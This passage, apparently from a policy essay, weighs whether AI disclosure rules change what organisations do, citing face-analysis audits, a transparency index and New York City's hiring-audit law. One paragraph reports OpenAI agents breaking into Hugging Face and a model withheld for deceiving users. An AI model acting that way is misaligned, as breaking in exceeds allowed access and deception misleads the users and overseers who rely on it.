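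The person who acts on a disclosure about AI will often be an official or an engineer, because an individual can rarely stop dealing with a tax authority. Services Australia had a duty to protect its portal and had staff who could do so, and disclosure worked quickly once it reached them. The data protection authority had similar power over the Dutch model's use of nationality. But a novelist who reads a vague summary of training data, or a borrower who learns only that a program scored their application, can do very little.

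On this view, much of the objection is right, because publishing information isn't enough. For each disclosure, lawmakers can ask who will receive it and what that person can make the organisation do.

### Has disclosure changed what organisations do?

Some of the best evidence comes from face analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Using only the programs' answers, they found error rates of between 21 and 35 per cent for darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the first results had been published. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31 and 23 per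 cent for the same group.

The comparison suggests that naming the companies made a difference. However, the study didn't assign companies at random, and the three named companies may have concentrated on the published test. They improved without anyone outside the companies having seen how their models worked.

The Transparency Index gives weaker evidence. All eight developers that it scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average. But the organisers had started asking companies to submit information directly, and the later fall in scores suggests that a public ranking doesn't ensure that companies maintain their gains.

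The effect of disclosure on OpenAI is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had plenty of reasons to cut off their internet access even without disclosure. The influence of publicity is clearer with the German wiki, because OpenAI promised its reporting rules the day after outsiders published their findings. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users. A bad test result can therefore stop a release, but it is unclear whether the prospect of publishing the result influenced that decision.

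A legal duty to disclose can also produce almost no disclosure. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and to notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer has broken the law, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out whether it has.
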